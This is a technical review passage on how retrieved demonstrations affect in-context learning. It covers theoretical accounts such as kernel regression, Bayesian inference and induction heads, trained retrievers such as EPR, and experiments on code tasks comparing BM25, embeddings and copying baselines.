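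Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, proved that an ideal statistical learner's predictions approach this formula as the number of demonstrations grows. The remaining error depends on how much the task's text differs from the learner's training text. They also point out that the formula resembles attention, in which a language model takes a weighted average of the information stored at earlier tokens. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes standard attention as kernel regression with the kernel $\exp(q\cdot k/\sqrt{d})$, where $q$ and $k$ are lists of $d$ numbers that the model computes for the current token and an earlier one.

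On this account, retrieving similar demonstrations should help because it leaves out distant cases, whose answers tend to differ from the query's and so bias the average. But the argument depends on similar inputs having similar answers, which is often not true of labels for faults.

In the bounds-check example, the query was faulty, and the retriever scored the safe candidate 0.89 and the faulty one 0.47. If the kernel is $\exp(s/0.1)$, where $s$ is the retriever's score, the weights are $e^{8.9}\approx 7{,}330$ and $e^{4.7}\approx 110$, so about 98% of the vote goes to "safe", the wrong label. It would take 67 demonstrations like the faulty one to outvote the safe one. With 0.5 in place of 0.1, "safe" still gets 70%. This calculation illustrates the theory and is not a measurement of any model. The value 0.1 is arbitrary, and the similarity a model computes internally may be nothing like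 the retriever's score.

Han and colleagues looked for such a vote inside GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers of 16 attention heads each. On a test of sentiment in film reviews, the heads put a good deal of attention on the labels of the demonstrations. They then used each head's attention weights as the kernel and compared the resulting vote with GPT-J's actual answer. The best head's vote agreed with GPT-J 89.2% of the time. GPT-J was right in 89.6% of cases and the vote in 86.4%, so they would have agreed only about 79% of the time if their errors were unrelated. In a broader comparison, the best head for each of five other tasks agreed with the model in 63% to 84% of cases. These figures somewhat overstate the support for the theory, because they come from the best of 448 heads.

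The kernel in those heads differed from ordinary semantic similarity. When Han and colleagues weighted the vote with two off-the-shelf sentence encoders instead, accuracy on the film reviews was 50.3% and 52.3%, close to chance. The heads that reproduced GPT-J's answers tended to attend to demonstrations for which GPT-J, given the text alone, would predict similar next words. The correlation was modest, but it suggests that a retriever's embedding is a proxy for whether the model would treat two inputs alike, a more specific property than semantic similarity.

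Han and colleagues acknowledge that a pure vote cannot explain why reordering the demonstrations changes a model's answers, since a weighted average does not depend on order, or why models often do well even when the labels are random.

### Working out the task

Random labels are less puzzling if demonstrations mainly tell the model what the task is. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that a document usually has one theme. A model trained to predict the next word has to infer that theme, and it can do the same with a prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the text looks like a list of people and nationalities, so "Marie Curie was" should continue with "Polish".

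In this account the model averages over possible tasks $\theta$, weighting each by how well it fits the demonstrations $D$ and the query $x$:

$$p(y\mid D,x)=\sum_{\theta}p(y\mid D,x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D,x)$$

Relative to the true task $\theta^*$, the weight of a rival task is proportional to $\exp(n\,r_n)$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and

$$r_n=\frac1n\log\frac{p(D,x\mid\theta)}{p(D,x\mid\theta^*)}$$

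If $r_n$ converges to a negative value, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially. Suppose there is one rival, initially as likely as the true task, and each demonstration is twice as probable under the true task. Five demonstrations then favour the true task by 32 to 1. A demonstration that fits both tasks equally well does not change the odds, however closely it resembles the query.

A prompt is an unusual document because it jumps between unrelated examples. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's predictions become optimal as demonstrations accumulate, mainly on the condition that each demonstration carries more information about the task than these jumps obscure. When tasks are too alike to meet this condition, longer examples still reduce the error, so the inputs as well as the labels help identify the task. Small networks trained on artificial data of this kind did learn from demonstrations,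 and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples.

The theorem assumes that the demonstrations are drawn independently and at random from the task, but retrieved demonstrations are not. It also gives little reason to choose new demonstrations for each query, because a fixed set can identify the task just as well. Similarity matters more if "task" is defined narrowly. For example, a pool for fault detection mixes errors in array bounds, memory and locking, and demonstrations similar to the query may help the model identify which kind of check it needs.

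Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, give an example of demonstrations that leave the task ambiguous. "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA → ?" fits both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", while "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul, USA → ?" fits only the largest city. A retriever that scored countries by their similarity to the USA would not be especially likely to pick Australia and Turkey.

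Their theorem gives an upper bound on the model's loss, or error, on a new prompt. The bound is the worst loss on prompts seen in training, multiplied by a factor of order $\kappa^{L^2}$. Here $\kappa$ is greater than 1 and grows with the distance between the new prompt and the training prompts. $L$ measures how sharply the loss can change when the prompt changes slightly, and it is large when the demonstrations leave the task ambiguous. With $\kappa=2$, raising $L$ from 1 to 2 increases the factor from 2 to 16. Because this is only an upper bound, a high value doesn't mean the actual error will be large. The proof also relies on a straight line between one prompt and another, although the points between two texts are not texts.

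There is evidence against taking the Bayesian account literally. If the order of the cases carries no information, the prediction of a learner that follows Bayes' rule should stay the same, on average, after it reads more cases generated from that prediction. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports that other researchers found language models violating this requirement, known as the martingale property. The models could still approximate Bayesian inference well enough for the account to be useful. The account also allows for correct demonstrations to do harm by changing the model's assumptions about the query. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) calls this contextual evidence shift.

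### Copying the closest demonstration

Catherine Olsson and colleagues proposed a more mechanical explanation, based on induction heads, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a prompt contains `release(lock)` and later `release(`, the head raises the probability of `lock`. This explanation predicts that lexical similarity matters a lot when choosing demonstrations, because shared tokens give the head something to match. It also predicts that the head will copy incorrect labels as readily as correct ones.

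The link to demonstrations is indirect because Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. A model can improve on this measure without becoming more accurate on a task when given solved examples.

In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-J did about as well with random labels as with correct ones when the demonstrations were chosen at random, but much worse with random labels when the demonstrations were the query's nearest neighbours. They call this the copying effect: a demonstration very close to the query pulls the prediction towards its own label. In one of their examples, the query is a review saying that a player "may be really cool" but isn't worth the price, and one demonstration is a review saying that the player isn't worth any price. When that demonstration's label changed from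 "terrible" to "great", so did the model's answer.

They then added an exact copy of the query to the demonstrations, with either the correct or the wrong label, and counted how often the model predicted the copy's label.

| Label on the copy | GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | GPT-NeoX (20 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Wrong | 73.9% | 81.7% |

The larger model copied labels more than the smaller one did. There were only two possible labels, so GPT-J was right just 26% of the time when the copy had the wrong one, compared with 84.4% on the same product reviews with ordinary, correctly labelled demonstrations.

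These percentages may overstate copying in everyday use. Lyu and colleagues obtained them with the "channel" method, which picks the label that makes the query's text most probable, rather than the label that is most probable after the text. The model can then very easily repeat an identical text from earlier in the prompt. A demonstration identical to the query is also an extreme case. The experiment cannot distinguish the weighted vote from the induction head, because the vote gives an identical input a very large weight and so predicts the same result.

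Lyu and colleagues also saw the copying effect when they built demonstrations without labelled data. They searched a large collection of text for sentences close to the query and gave each a random label. With the channel method, GPT-J averaged 58.5% on six data sets, slightly worse than the 60.7% it reached with random sentences and random labels. Two changes raised the average to 65.8%. They replaced each match with the sentence next to it in the source text, which has a similar style but is less close to the query. They also replaced the labels with synonyms, such as "good" for "great", so that the model could not copy the exact word. With ordinary prompting, the same changes added 1.7 points on those six sets and 10.9 on three others.

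Retrieved demonstrations usually have correct labels, so the copying effect could explain the gains from nearest-neighbour selection. It could also explain any failures on near-identical code, where the neighbour's label is correct for the neighbour but wrong for the query.

### Theory for retrieved demonstrations

Some recent theory deals with retrieval directly. Li and Long (2026), in *The Price of Choosing Examples*, analyse a simple case in which every answer is a weighted sum of the input's features plus random noise. The learner doesn't know the weights and estimates them from the demonstrations. Its expected squared error on a query $x$ is

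$$\sigma^2+x^\top\left(\tau^{-2}I+\sigma^{-2}X^\top X\right)^{-1}x$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $\tau^2$ the variance of the unknown weights before any data, $I$ the identity matrix, and $X$ a matrix with one demonstration's input in each row. The first term is unavoidable. The second depends on which inputs the retriever picks.

With $\sigma=\tau=1$ and a query and five demonstrations all of length 1, the second term is 1/6 if all five demonstrations point in the query's direction. If all five are at right angles to the query, the term is 1, the same as with no demonstrations. In this setting, retrieving similar inputs provably reduces the error. But a retriever based on cosine similarity would rank an input pointing in exactly the opposite direction last, even though it is just as informative, because the learner can reverse the sign.

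The model also assumes that answers change gradually with the input, so the proof offers no assurance about faults.

Retrieving more demonstrations means including ones further from the query. *Retrieval-Guided Fine-Tuning as Noisy Estimation* (2026) reports that Guo and colleagues (2025) derived an upper limit on how many examples are worth retrieving when an example's noise grows in proportion to its distance from the query.

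Li and Long mainly study a bias that affects any comparison of retrievers. A developer who tries many prompt recipes on the same test queries and reports the best score will overstate that recipe's accuracy, because the winner was partly lucky. If $M$ recipes are equally good, the best score exceeds their true accuracy by roughly $s\sqrt{2\ln M/n}$, where $n$ is the number of queries and $s$ is the standard deviation of the score on a single query. For 64 recipes that are all 80% accurate, tested on 100 queries, the bias is about 11 percentage points. It is smaller when the recipes fail on the same queries. Experiments with GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B on sorting bank customers' questions confirmed that the bias grows as the formula predicts. Tuning a retriever's weights, such as SCCLLM's 0.7, can introduce the same bias, so a developer who does this needs fresh queries to measure the result.

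### Training a retriever on the model's answers

A developer can sidestep the question of which similarity matters by letting the language model grade the demonstrations. Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, introduced the best-known method, EPR, short for Efficient Prompt Retriever. It works as follows:

1. For each training example, with input $x$ and answer $y$, BM25 finds 50 other examples whose answers resemble $y$. The answer is known during training, so this is allowed.
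2. A language model reads each candidate $e$ followed by $x$, and EPR records the probability $p(y\mid e,x)$ that it assigns to the correct answer.
3. The five candidates with the highest probability become positive examples, and the five with the lowest become negative ones.
4. Two encoders, one for queries and one for demonstrations, learn to give positives a higher similarity to $x$ than negatives.
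5. For a new query, the retriever takes the pool items with the highest similarity, without running the language model on any candidates.

Step 4 is called contrastive learning. If $s(x,e)$ is the product of the two embeddings, $e^+$ a positive example and $e_j^-$ the negatives, training minimises

$$-\log\frac{\exp s(x,e^+)}{\exp s(x,e^+)+\sum_j\exp s(x,e_j^-)}$$

The value falls as the positive's similarity rises above that of the others. All 50 candidates already resemble the right answer, so the encoders have to learn finer distinctions than BM25 makes.

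Rubin and colleagues tested EPR on three tasks that require turning ordinary sentences into formal representations. In BREAK, the model splits a question into steps, and in MTOP and SMCalFlow it turns requests to a digital assistant into commands. They used GPT-Neo, an open model from 2021 with 2.7 billion parameters, both to score the candidate demonstrations and to produce the answers.

| Selection | BREAK | MTOP | SMCalFlow |
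|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7% | 7.3% | 8.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 21.6% | 48.7% | 43.6% |
| BM25 | 26.0% | 52.9% | 46.1% |
| EPR | 31.9% | 64.2% | 54.3% |
| Model's own grades, with the answer known | 43.1% | 71.6% | 73.7% |

Lexical similarity beat sentence embeddings on all three tasks, and training on the model's feedback beat both. The last row shows how much a better retriever could still gain, but its method is not usable because it needs the correct answer.

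EPR's training signal has its own flaws. In a test on BREAK with a single demonstration, the candidate that made the right answer most probable led the model to that answer in 33.3% of cases, while at least one of the 50 candidates did so in 53.6%. Some of that gap is luck, because the model had 50 chances instead of one. EPR also scores each candidate alone, although the final prompt contains many demonstrations.

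The retriever's choices carried over to other models. With GPT-Neo as the grader, EPR raised Codex's accuracy on a sample of MTOP to 66.1%, from 60.6% with BM25. On BREAK, using Codex as the grader made almost no difference (29.3% against 29.5%). Much of what makes a demonstration useful was evidently the same for these models, all from 2020 and 2021.

Rubin and colleagues also checked how much GPT-Neo copied from its demonstrations. They masked the words that an output shared with its query and compared the remaining structure with those of the demonstrations. On MTOP, 84.5% of outputs had the same structure as some demonstration, and 71.6% of those were correct, compared with 23.4% of outputs with a new structure. On BREAK, the copied patterns came mostly from the highest-ranked demonstrations. These results fit the copying account, although queries whose structure already exists in the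 pool may simply be easier.

### What trained retrievers learn

EPR shows that the model's feedback contains information beyond word overlap, but not what that information is. In *Unraveling the Mechanics of Learning-Based Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined retrievers trained with EPR on ten data sets, five for classification and five for generating text or code. They proposed that training makes a retriever combine several levels of similarity between inputs, in proportions that suit the task, and favour demonstrations whose answers resemble the query's.

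To separate the levels, Liu, Wang and colleagues used each of the twelve layers of the original BERT, a language encoder, as a retriever and counted how often it ranked EPR's positive example in its top ten. Earlier research had found that BERT's lower layers mostly capture surface features such as words, its middle layers grammar, and its upper layers meaning. The best layer for retrieval varied by task and was not always the last, which developers normally use.

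They then compared the trained retriever with each original layer by centred kernel alignment, or CKA. This measure shows whether two encoders arrange the same texts in the same way. Each encoder's embeddings form a matrix $X$ with one row per text, and $K=XX^\top$ lists the similarity of every pair of texts. With a matrix $H$ that subtracts the averages, the measure for encoders $a$ and $b$ is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(K_aHK_bH)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K_aHK_aH)\,\operatorname{tr}(K_bHK_bH)}}$$

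where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. CKA is 1 when the two arrangements match up to rotation and scale. Over up to 2,000 texts per task, the trained retrievers resembled different layers for different tasks. For NL2Bash, which turns English into shell commands, and HellaSwag, which asks for the likely next event in a scene, they were closer to the lower layers. BM25 also beat BERT's last layer on those two tasks, by 58.8% to 52.5% and 43.4% to 41.1%.

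This is indirect evidence for combining kinds of similarity. Liu, Wang and colleagues rescaled the CKA scores for display, so the scores show which layer a retriever resembles most but not how strongly, and neighbouring layers of BERT are much alike. The layers also correspond only loosely to kinds of similarity. BERT's middle layers reflect English grammar, which is very different from the edit distance between syntax trees in SCCLLM. The result supports the general idea of mixing levels by task but does not confirm any particular formula for code.

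In EPR's training data, the positive examples had answers closer to the query's correct answer than the negative examples did. The trained retriever also picked demonstrations with answers closer to the correct one than random choice, BM25 or BERT did, especially in classification. The retriever has no access to the query's answer, so it must in effect be predicting it from the input.

Liu, Wang and colleagues used each idea to build a method that takes less compute than EPR. EPR needed about 200,000 runs of the language model per task to grade candidates, and the new methods need none.

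Multi-level Similarity Maximization, which uses no labels, groups BERT's layers by CKA and keeps three representative ones. For each query, it ranks a sample of 256 pool items with each layer, then adjusts the layers' weights so that the combined ranking agrees as closely as possible with the individual rankings.

Test Task Fine-tuning (TTF) trains an encoder to predict the answers to the examples in the pool. Inputs with the same label end up close together in the encoder's embedding space, and the retriever picks the query's nearest neighbours there as demonstrations. For generation tasks, the encoder is part of T5, a model that reads one text and writes another.

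The table gives average scores with GPT-Neo and up to 20 demonstrations.

| Selection | Five classification tasks | Five generation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.7% | 13.6% |
| BM25 | 47.5% | 46.5% |
| BERT, last layer | 47.9% | 45.5% |
| MLSM | 49.4% | 48.6% |
| EPR | 55.7% | 53.4% |
| TTF | 61.1% | 48.8% |

Blending levels of similarity, as MLSM does, improved on the better of BM25 and BERT by 1.4 points in classification and 2.1 in generation. Matching answers, as TTF does, helped far more in classification, where TTF beat BERT's last layer by 13 points. When Liu, Wang and colleagues used TTF's encoder in MLSM, the classification average fell to 53.7%, so mixing in the other levels made the useful one less effective. In generation, answers vary too much for TTF to predict them well, and EPR stayed ahead.

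Input similarity even hurt performance on one task, the multiple-choice question set CommonsenseQA, where random demonstrations gave 42.3%, BERT 35.9% and EPR 38.7%. Only TTF did better than random choice, with 47.8%.

TTF's success may mostly reflect its encoder's accuracy. The encoder is trained to predict labels, so it is already a classifier. It could predict the input's label and fill the prompt with demonstrations that have that label, which GPT-Neo then copies. The main comparison doesn't include the trained encoder on its own, so it can't show how much GPT-Neo contributed. For fault detection, this approach is circular, because a retriever that reliably picked demonstrations with the right label would already have to determine whether the function was faulty.

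The advantage also shrank on stronger models. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested four of the data sets with Llama 3 8B, a 2024 Meta model, and random demonstrations averaged 55.2%, BERT 56.1%, EPR 55.8%, TTF 57.7% and MLSM 58.1%. With GPT-3.5 and 20 demonstrations on four classification tasks, plain BERT similarity averaged 64.6%, ahead of both methods that match answers, TTF (63.3%) and EPR (62.6%). On judging whether two sentences mean the same, EPR lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 71.3% to 64.2%. Liu, Wang and colleagues suspect that the retriever sometimes predicted the wrong answer, and that its demonstrations then misled GPT-3.5 on questions it could have answered on its own.

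## Experiments that compare selection methods

To test whether similar demonstrations help, researchers fix the model, task, test queries, prompt template and number of demonstrations, and vary only how the demonstrations are chosen. They run the queries with random demonstrations and with those each retriever selects. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the selection caused the difference.

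Selecting demonstrations by similarity also changes other things about them. Retrieved demonstrations tend to have answers that resemble one another, and in a labelling task most of them may share a label, which suggests that answer whatever the query is. Random baselines also differ between studies. Gao and colleagues drew three random sets and used each one for all queries, so their retrieved demonstrations differed from the random ones both in similarity and in being chosen separately for each query. Trad and Chehab (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Few-Shot Prompting Versus Fine-Tuning for Code Vulnerability Detection*, drew a new random set for every query, which isolates the effect of similarity better.

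### How much retrieval adds on code

Four studies applied this design to code, with models from 2022 to 2024.

In *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Summarizers*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave the 2022 version of Codex ten demonstrations and had it write comments for Java functions. They specified the kind of comment, such as what a function does or how to use it, and retrieved only demonstrations of that kind. Their lexical retriever dropped Java keywords, split names into their parts and ranked the pool by Jaccard index. Gao and colleagues gave the same version of Codex four demonstrations and had it write comments, fix bugs and write short Python programs from descriptions. They compared BM25 with three encoders.

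In *An Empirical Study on Commit Message Generation using LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied commit messages, the short notes in which developers describe a change to their code. They gave 16 demonstrations to the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo. Trad and Chehab gave ten demonstrations to Google's 2024 model Gemini-1.5-Flash and had it name the types of vulnerability in a function.

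In the table, "words" means the Jaccard index or BM25, depending on which the study used. Wu and colleagues used both, so the table gives the better result. For Gao and colleagues, the last column gives the result for the best of the three encoders.

| Study | Task | Measure | Random | Words | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Comments, Funcom | BLEU | 33.4 | 64.5 | 65.9 |
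| Geng and colleagues | Comments, TLCodeSum | BLEU | 27.2 | 60.7 | 62.8 |
| Gao and colleagues | Comments, TLCodeSum | BLEU | 17.3 | 37.0 | 36.9 |
| Gao and colleagues | Comments, CodeSearchNet | BLEU | 19.6 | 22.4 | 22.3 |
| Gao and colleagues | Bug fixing, short functions | Exact match | 10.0% | 30.5% | 29.9% |
| Gao and colleagues | Bug fixing, longer functions | Exact match | 7.3% | 21.9% | 19.2% |
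| Gao and colleagues | Python from descriptions | Exact match | 16.0% | 18.5% | 16.3% |
| Wu and colleagues | Commit messages | BLEU | 13.4 | 19.3 | 18.9 |
| Trad and Chehab | Vulnerability types | F1 | 65.7% | not tested | 71.4% |

The better retriever beat random choice in every row, by 2.5 to more than 35 points. Two of the rows from Gao and colleagues show how much the gain depends on the data. The model, programming language, task and number of demonstrations were the same for CodeSearchNet and TLCodeSum, and random demonstrations gave similar scores on both. Yet BM25 improved on random choice by 2.7 points on CodeSearchNet and 19.7 on TLCodeSum. The most likely reason is that TLCodeSum's pool contains much closer matches for its test functions. Developers therefore have to measure the gain from retrieval on their own pool.

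A gain of 2.7 points is also not much larger than the gap between the best and worst random sets of demonstrations, which was about 2.5 points in comment writing.

In the bug-fixing task, Codex had to repair a faulty function, given a short instruction from the developer. Choosing demonstrations with BM25 tripled the share of repairs that matched the developer's exactly. The gain looked much smaller in BLEU, which rose only from 87.0 to 88.1 on the longer functions, because a faulty function and its repair are so similar that a model scores well even if it changes almost nothing.

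For Python programs, a fixed set of demonstrations did better than most of the retrievers. Gao and colleagues sorted the pool into clusters and took one random example from each, which gave 17.0% exact matches. All three encoders, which chose new demonstrations for every query, gave between 16.0% and 16.3%. The gap is only about four or five of the 500 test questions, but embedding similarity had no visible benefit on this task. BM25 got about seven more questions right than the clustered set.

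### Learning or copying

Developers often paste code from one project into another, so a random split of a large collection may put one copy in the demonstration pool and the other in the test set. Such duplicates, which also affect Big-Vul, can raise a retriever's score without the model learning anything from its demonstrations.

Models readily repeat the label of a demonstration that is an exact copy of the query. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) tested this with short online texts that either advertise illegal goods and services or are harmless. They hid a copy of the query, with its correct label, among dozens of unrelated demonstrations. Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3-small, open models from 2023 and 2024, stayed close to perfect accuracy.

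Gao and colleagues removed duplicates from TLCodeSum's test set, which cut it from 8,714 functions to 6,489. The large gain on that set was measured after this removal, but near copies, such as two functions that differ in one variable name, could still explain much of it. They describe no such cleaning for the bug-fixing data, where exact matches tripled, so some of those repairs may also have had a duplicate in the pool.

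Geng and colleagues do not describe any check for duplicates, and some of their scores are high enough to raise suspicion of duplication. For comments that state a property of a function, such as the condition under which it returns true, Codex scored 36.2 BLEU with random demonstrations and 86.3 with demonstrations selected by embeddings. A comment that scores 86.3 shares nearly all its wording with the developer's, and the code alone seldom determines a comment's wording that closely.

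In another experiment that supports this, they had Codex write many comments for each function and kept the one closest to the comment of the most similar function in the pool. This selection rule uses the query's code only to find the similar function, yet it raised BLEU on Funcom from 65.9 to 72.4. The similar function's comment must often have been close to the right answer.

A retrieved demonstration can also help without being copied. One function in the data, `playPrevious`, plays the previous video in a list. Given a random demonstration, Codex wrote that it plays the next song or video. When the retriever instead supplied `playFirstInQueue`, with a comment about playing the first item in a queue, Codex correctly wrote "previous", a word that does not appear in that comment. Codex had apparently learned from the demonstration to take the adjective from the function's name, which is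 the kind of learning that retrieval is meant to produce.

Human ratings rose much less than BLEU. Six people with at least five years of Java experience rated comments on 100 functions without knowing their origin. Retrieval by embeddings raised the average usefulness rating from 3.1 to 3.7 out of 5, while BLEU roughly doubled.

### The baseline without a model

Researchers can measure copying directly by leaving out the language model and submitting the nearest neighbour's answer. In earlier comparisons of this kind, GPT-3 clearly beat its neighbours' answers on factual questions, but SCCLLM was only 2.2 BLEU points ahead of the system that copies comments.

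Wu and colleagues included such a system, NNGen, which finds the most similar code change by counting words and reuses that change's message. The table gives BLEU scores on their three test sets.

| Test set | Copying the nearest message | GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Established benchmark | 17.98 | 18.04 |
| Newer commits, same projects | 26.90 | 32.99 |
| Newer commits, other projects and languages | 26.69 | 32.63 |

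On the established benchmark, the model scored no higher than NNGen, even though retrieved demonstrations had raised its score by almost six points over random ones. Comparing selectors alone would not have shown this. On the two newer sets, the model scored about six points higher than NNGen. It can't have memorised the messages in those sets, because the commits date from 2022 or later, after the end of GPT-3.5-Turbo's training data. Wu and colleagues filtered out uninformative messages but describe no check for near-identical changes across the pool and test set. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because NNGen measures similarity differently and copies one message, while the model read 16.

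BLEU is a poor measure of commit message quality, which makes the apparent tie less meaningful. COME, a fine-tuned system, had a BLEU score of 25.07 on the established benchmark, well above GPT-3.5-Turbo's. But three human raters gave COME's messages 3.15 out of 5 for informativeness, compared with 4.08 for GPT-3.5-Turbo's and 3.55 for the developers' own. Fine-tuning had apparently taught COME to reproduce the developers' poor messages. Wu and colleagues also read 200 messages by the two best language models, all of which had scored zero on every automatic measure, and judged 58.5% of the messages correct. GPT-3.5-Turbo's messages may therefore have been better than those NNGen copied, but the raters did not see NNGen's.

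Some failures came from demonstrations whose messages were uninformative or whose changes were too unlike the query. When Wu and colleagues reran those cases without demonstrations, the problem disappeared in all of them.

Trad and Chehab ran the baseline on a task with fixed labels, where wording has no effect on the score. Their data cover four types of vulnerability, including buffer overflows and null pointer errors, and a function can have several. The baseline retrieved the *k* nearest functions and predicted every label that any of them carried. With ten neighbours, its F1 was 59.9%, far below the 71.4% for Gemini with ten retrieved demonstrations.

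That rule makes the baseline unfairly weak, because each additional neighbour can only add labels. With ten neighbours, the baseline found 98.2% of the true labels, but only 43.1% of the labels it predicted were correct. These figures and the share of correct yes-or-no decisions per label (53.2%) imply that it predicted about 3.2 of the four types for each function, while the true number averaged 1.4. A vote among the neighbours would have been a better baseline.

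Copying from a single neighbour avoids this problem.

| Method | Functions with exactly the right set of labels |
|---|---|
| Gemini, no demonstrations | 17.4% |
| Gemini, ten random demonstrations | 38.9% |
| Labels of the single nearest function, no model | 41.8% |
| Gemini, ten retrieved demonstrations | 48.6% |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 84.8% |

Copying one neighbour's labels thus beat a language model with ten random demonstrations. Gemini scored 6.8 points higher than copying when its prompt contained ten neighbours, so the model did contribute something. The fine-tuned CodeBERT, a far smaller model from 2020, beat every prompt by a wide margin, which shows that the labelled data held much useful information that Gemini did not get from ten demonstrations.

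The experiment also covers a narrower task than the paper's title suggests. Trad and Chehab excluded all functions without a vulnerability, and their prompt tells the model that the code is vulnerable. The model only has to identify the type of vulnerability, which a neighbour with similar code may well share. The experiment does not test whether retrieval helps a model decide if a function is vulnerable.

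| Study | Duplicates between pool and test set | Baseline without a model |
|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | No check described | None |
| Gao and colleagues | Removed from TLCodeSum | None |
| Wu and colleagues | No check described | Copied the nearest message |
| Trad and Chehab | No check described | Combined the neighbours' labels |

None of the four studies did both. The largest gains, those on Funcom and TLCodeSum, come from experiments without a baseline.

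### Word overlap or embeddings

On code tasks, neither lexical nor semantic similarity is consistently better. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference between the Jaccard index, BM25 and OpenAI's embeddings for commit messages, although all three were significantly better than random choice. Gao and colleagues found that BM25 matched the encoders on comments and beat them on most of the other tasks. But when they repeated the Python task with ChatGPT, the encoder UniXcoder did slightly better than BM25 (14.3% exact matches versus 13.5%).

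Word overlap and embeddings nearly tie in Geng and colleagues' averages, but each has a large lead on some kinds of comment. Word overlap led by 50.5 BLEU to 40.4 on Funcom for comments on what a function does, while embeddings led by 86.3 to 79.6 for comments on a function's properties. The published averages count all five kinds of comment equally, but almost two-thirds of the test functions have comments on what the function does. If each function counts equally, word overlap leads with a score of about 57, compared with 52 for embeddings and 34 for random choice. The total gain from retrieval is also smaller than the published averages suggest.

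BM25 is therefore a sensible first choice for code. It needs no encoder, and programmers reuse names and library calls so consistently that shared tokens are a good indicator of what a function is for.

There is less reason to rely on shared words in ordinary language. In the experiments on illegal advertising, embeddings matched or beat BM25 with Mistral-7B, and both beat random choice. More than two-thirds of the texts were in Chinese and a fifth in English, with several other languages among the rest, and the advertisers disguise their wording to evade filters. Two advertisements for the same thing may therefore share few words, but a multilingual encoder can still place them close together. As the number of demonstrations grew, the advantage over random selection shrank when the model only had to separate illegal from harmless texts, but persisted when it had to choose among 13 categories.

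An experiment on academic papers seems to favour choosing demonstrations by word overlap. In *Automatic Generation of Highlights for Academic Paper Via Prompt-based Learning*, Xiang, Zhang and Zhang (2026) used GPT-3.5-Turbo, again in its June 2023 version, to turn abstracts into short lists of main points. They scored the lists by ROUGE-1, which counts single words shared with the list the paper's authors wrote.

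| Demonstrations | Random | Embeddings | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.17 | 36.04 | 37.61 |
| 2 | 36.85 | 35.95 | 38.24 |
| 4 | 37.20 | 36.32 | 36.98 |
| 6 | 37.70 | 37.68 | 37.18 |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that surface features may matter more than meaning when choosing demonstrations, but the evidence is weak. Selection by word overlap scored highest with one and two demonstrations but lowest with six, and the largest gap between methods is 2.3 points on a test set of 150 papers. On another data set, four random draws of a single demonstration gave scores from 36.08 to 38.99, a wider spread than any of those gaps. The random baseline may also contain an error, because its three scores for one demonstration are identical to the averages reported for that other data set. A cautious reading is that selection hardly mattered for this task, because the abstract already contains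 what the model needs and the demonstrations mainly show the format.

Embeddings outperform BM25 most clearly at judging whether one sentence follows from another. On one such test, Kweon and colleagues found that choosing nearest neighbours by embedding raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 20 points over random choice, while BM25 raised it by only four. On common-sense questions, BM25 was 3.6 points worse than random choice for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

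### Covering the query and using the model's response

Kweon and colleagues also compared several methods that avoid repetitive demonstrations, take account of what the model already knows, or do both.

Set-BSR, which Gupta and colleagues proposed in 2023, addresses repetition among the selected demonstrations. It compares the query and the demonstrations token by token, using embeddings that reflect each token's context, and picks a set in which every part of the query has a close match in at least one demonstration. Like the translation method SCOI, it rewards coverage by the whole set, but it counts tokens with similar meanings as matches, as well as identical ones.

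Kweon and colleagues' own method, TopicK, covers topics instead of tokens. It first builds a list of topics from the pool, with GPT-4o picking out the main ones for each example, and trains a small network to predict topics from an embedding. It also runs the language model once on every pool item without demonstrations, to find out which topics the model handles badly. The score of a demonstration $d$ for a query $x$ is

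$$r(x,d)=\sum_{t}\frac{x_t\,d_t}{m_t}$$

where $x_t$ is how strongly the query requires topic $t$, $d_t$ is how well the demonstration covers it, and $m_t$ is the model's accuracy on that topic. Suppose a biology question requires "herbivores" at 0.9 and "carnivores" at 0.6, and the model's accuracy on these topics is 0.4 and 0.8. A demonstration that fully covers only herbivores scores 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, while one that fully covers only carnivores scores 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. After each choice, TopicK counts only the coverage that a further demonstration would add. It also adds a weighted cosine similarity to the score, so it supplements ordinary similarity and does not replace it.

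TopK + ConE, a method from 2024, shortlists the query's nearest neighbours (TopK) and then prefers the demonstrations after which the language model assigns the query's text the highest probability. EPR instead learns from the probability of the correct answer, which is available only during training. ConE needs no training because the query's text is always available, but for each query it needs a separate run of the model for every shortlisted candidate.

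Kweon and colleagues tested all of these on six sets of questions in ordinary language. The table averages their results over the six sets and over three Llama models from 2024, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

| Selection | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 60.4% |
| BM25 | 62.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 67.0% |
| Set-BSR | 68.5% |
| TopK + ConE | 68.5% |
| TopicK | 69.7% |

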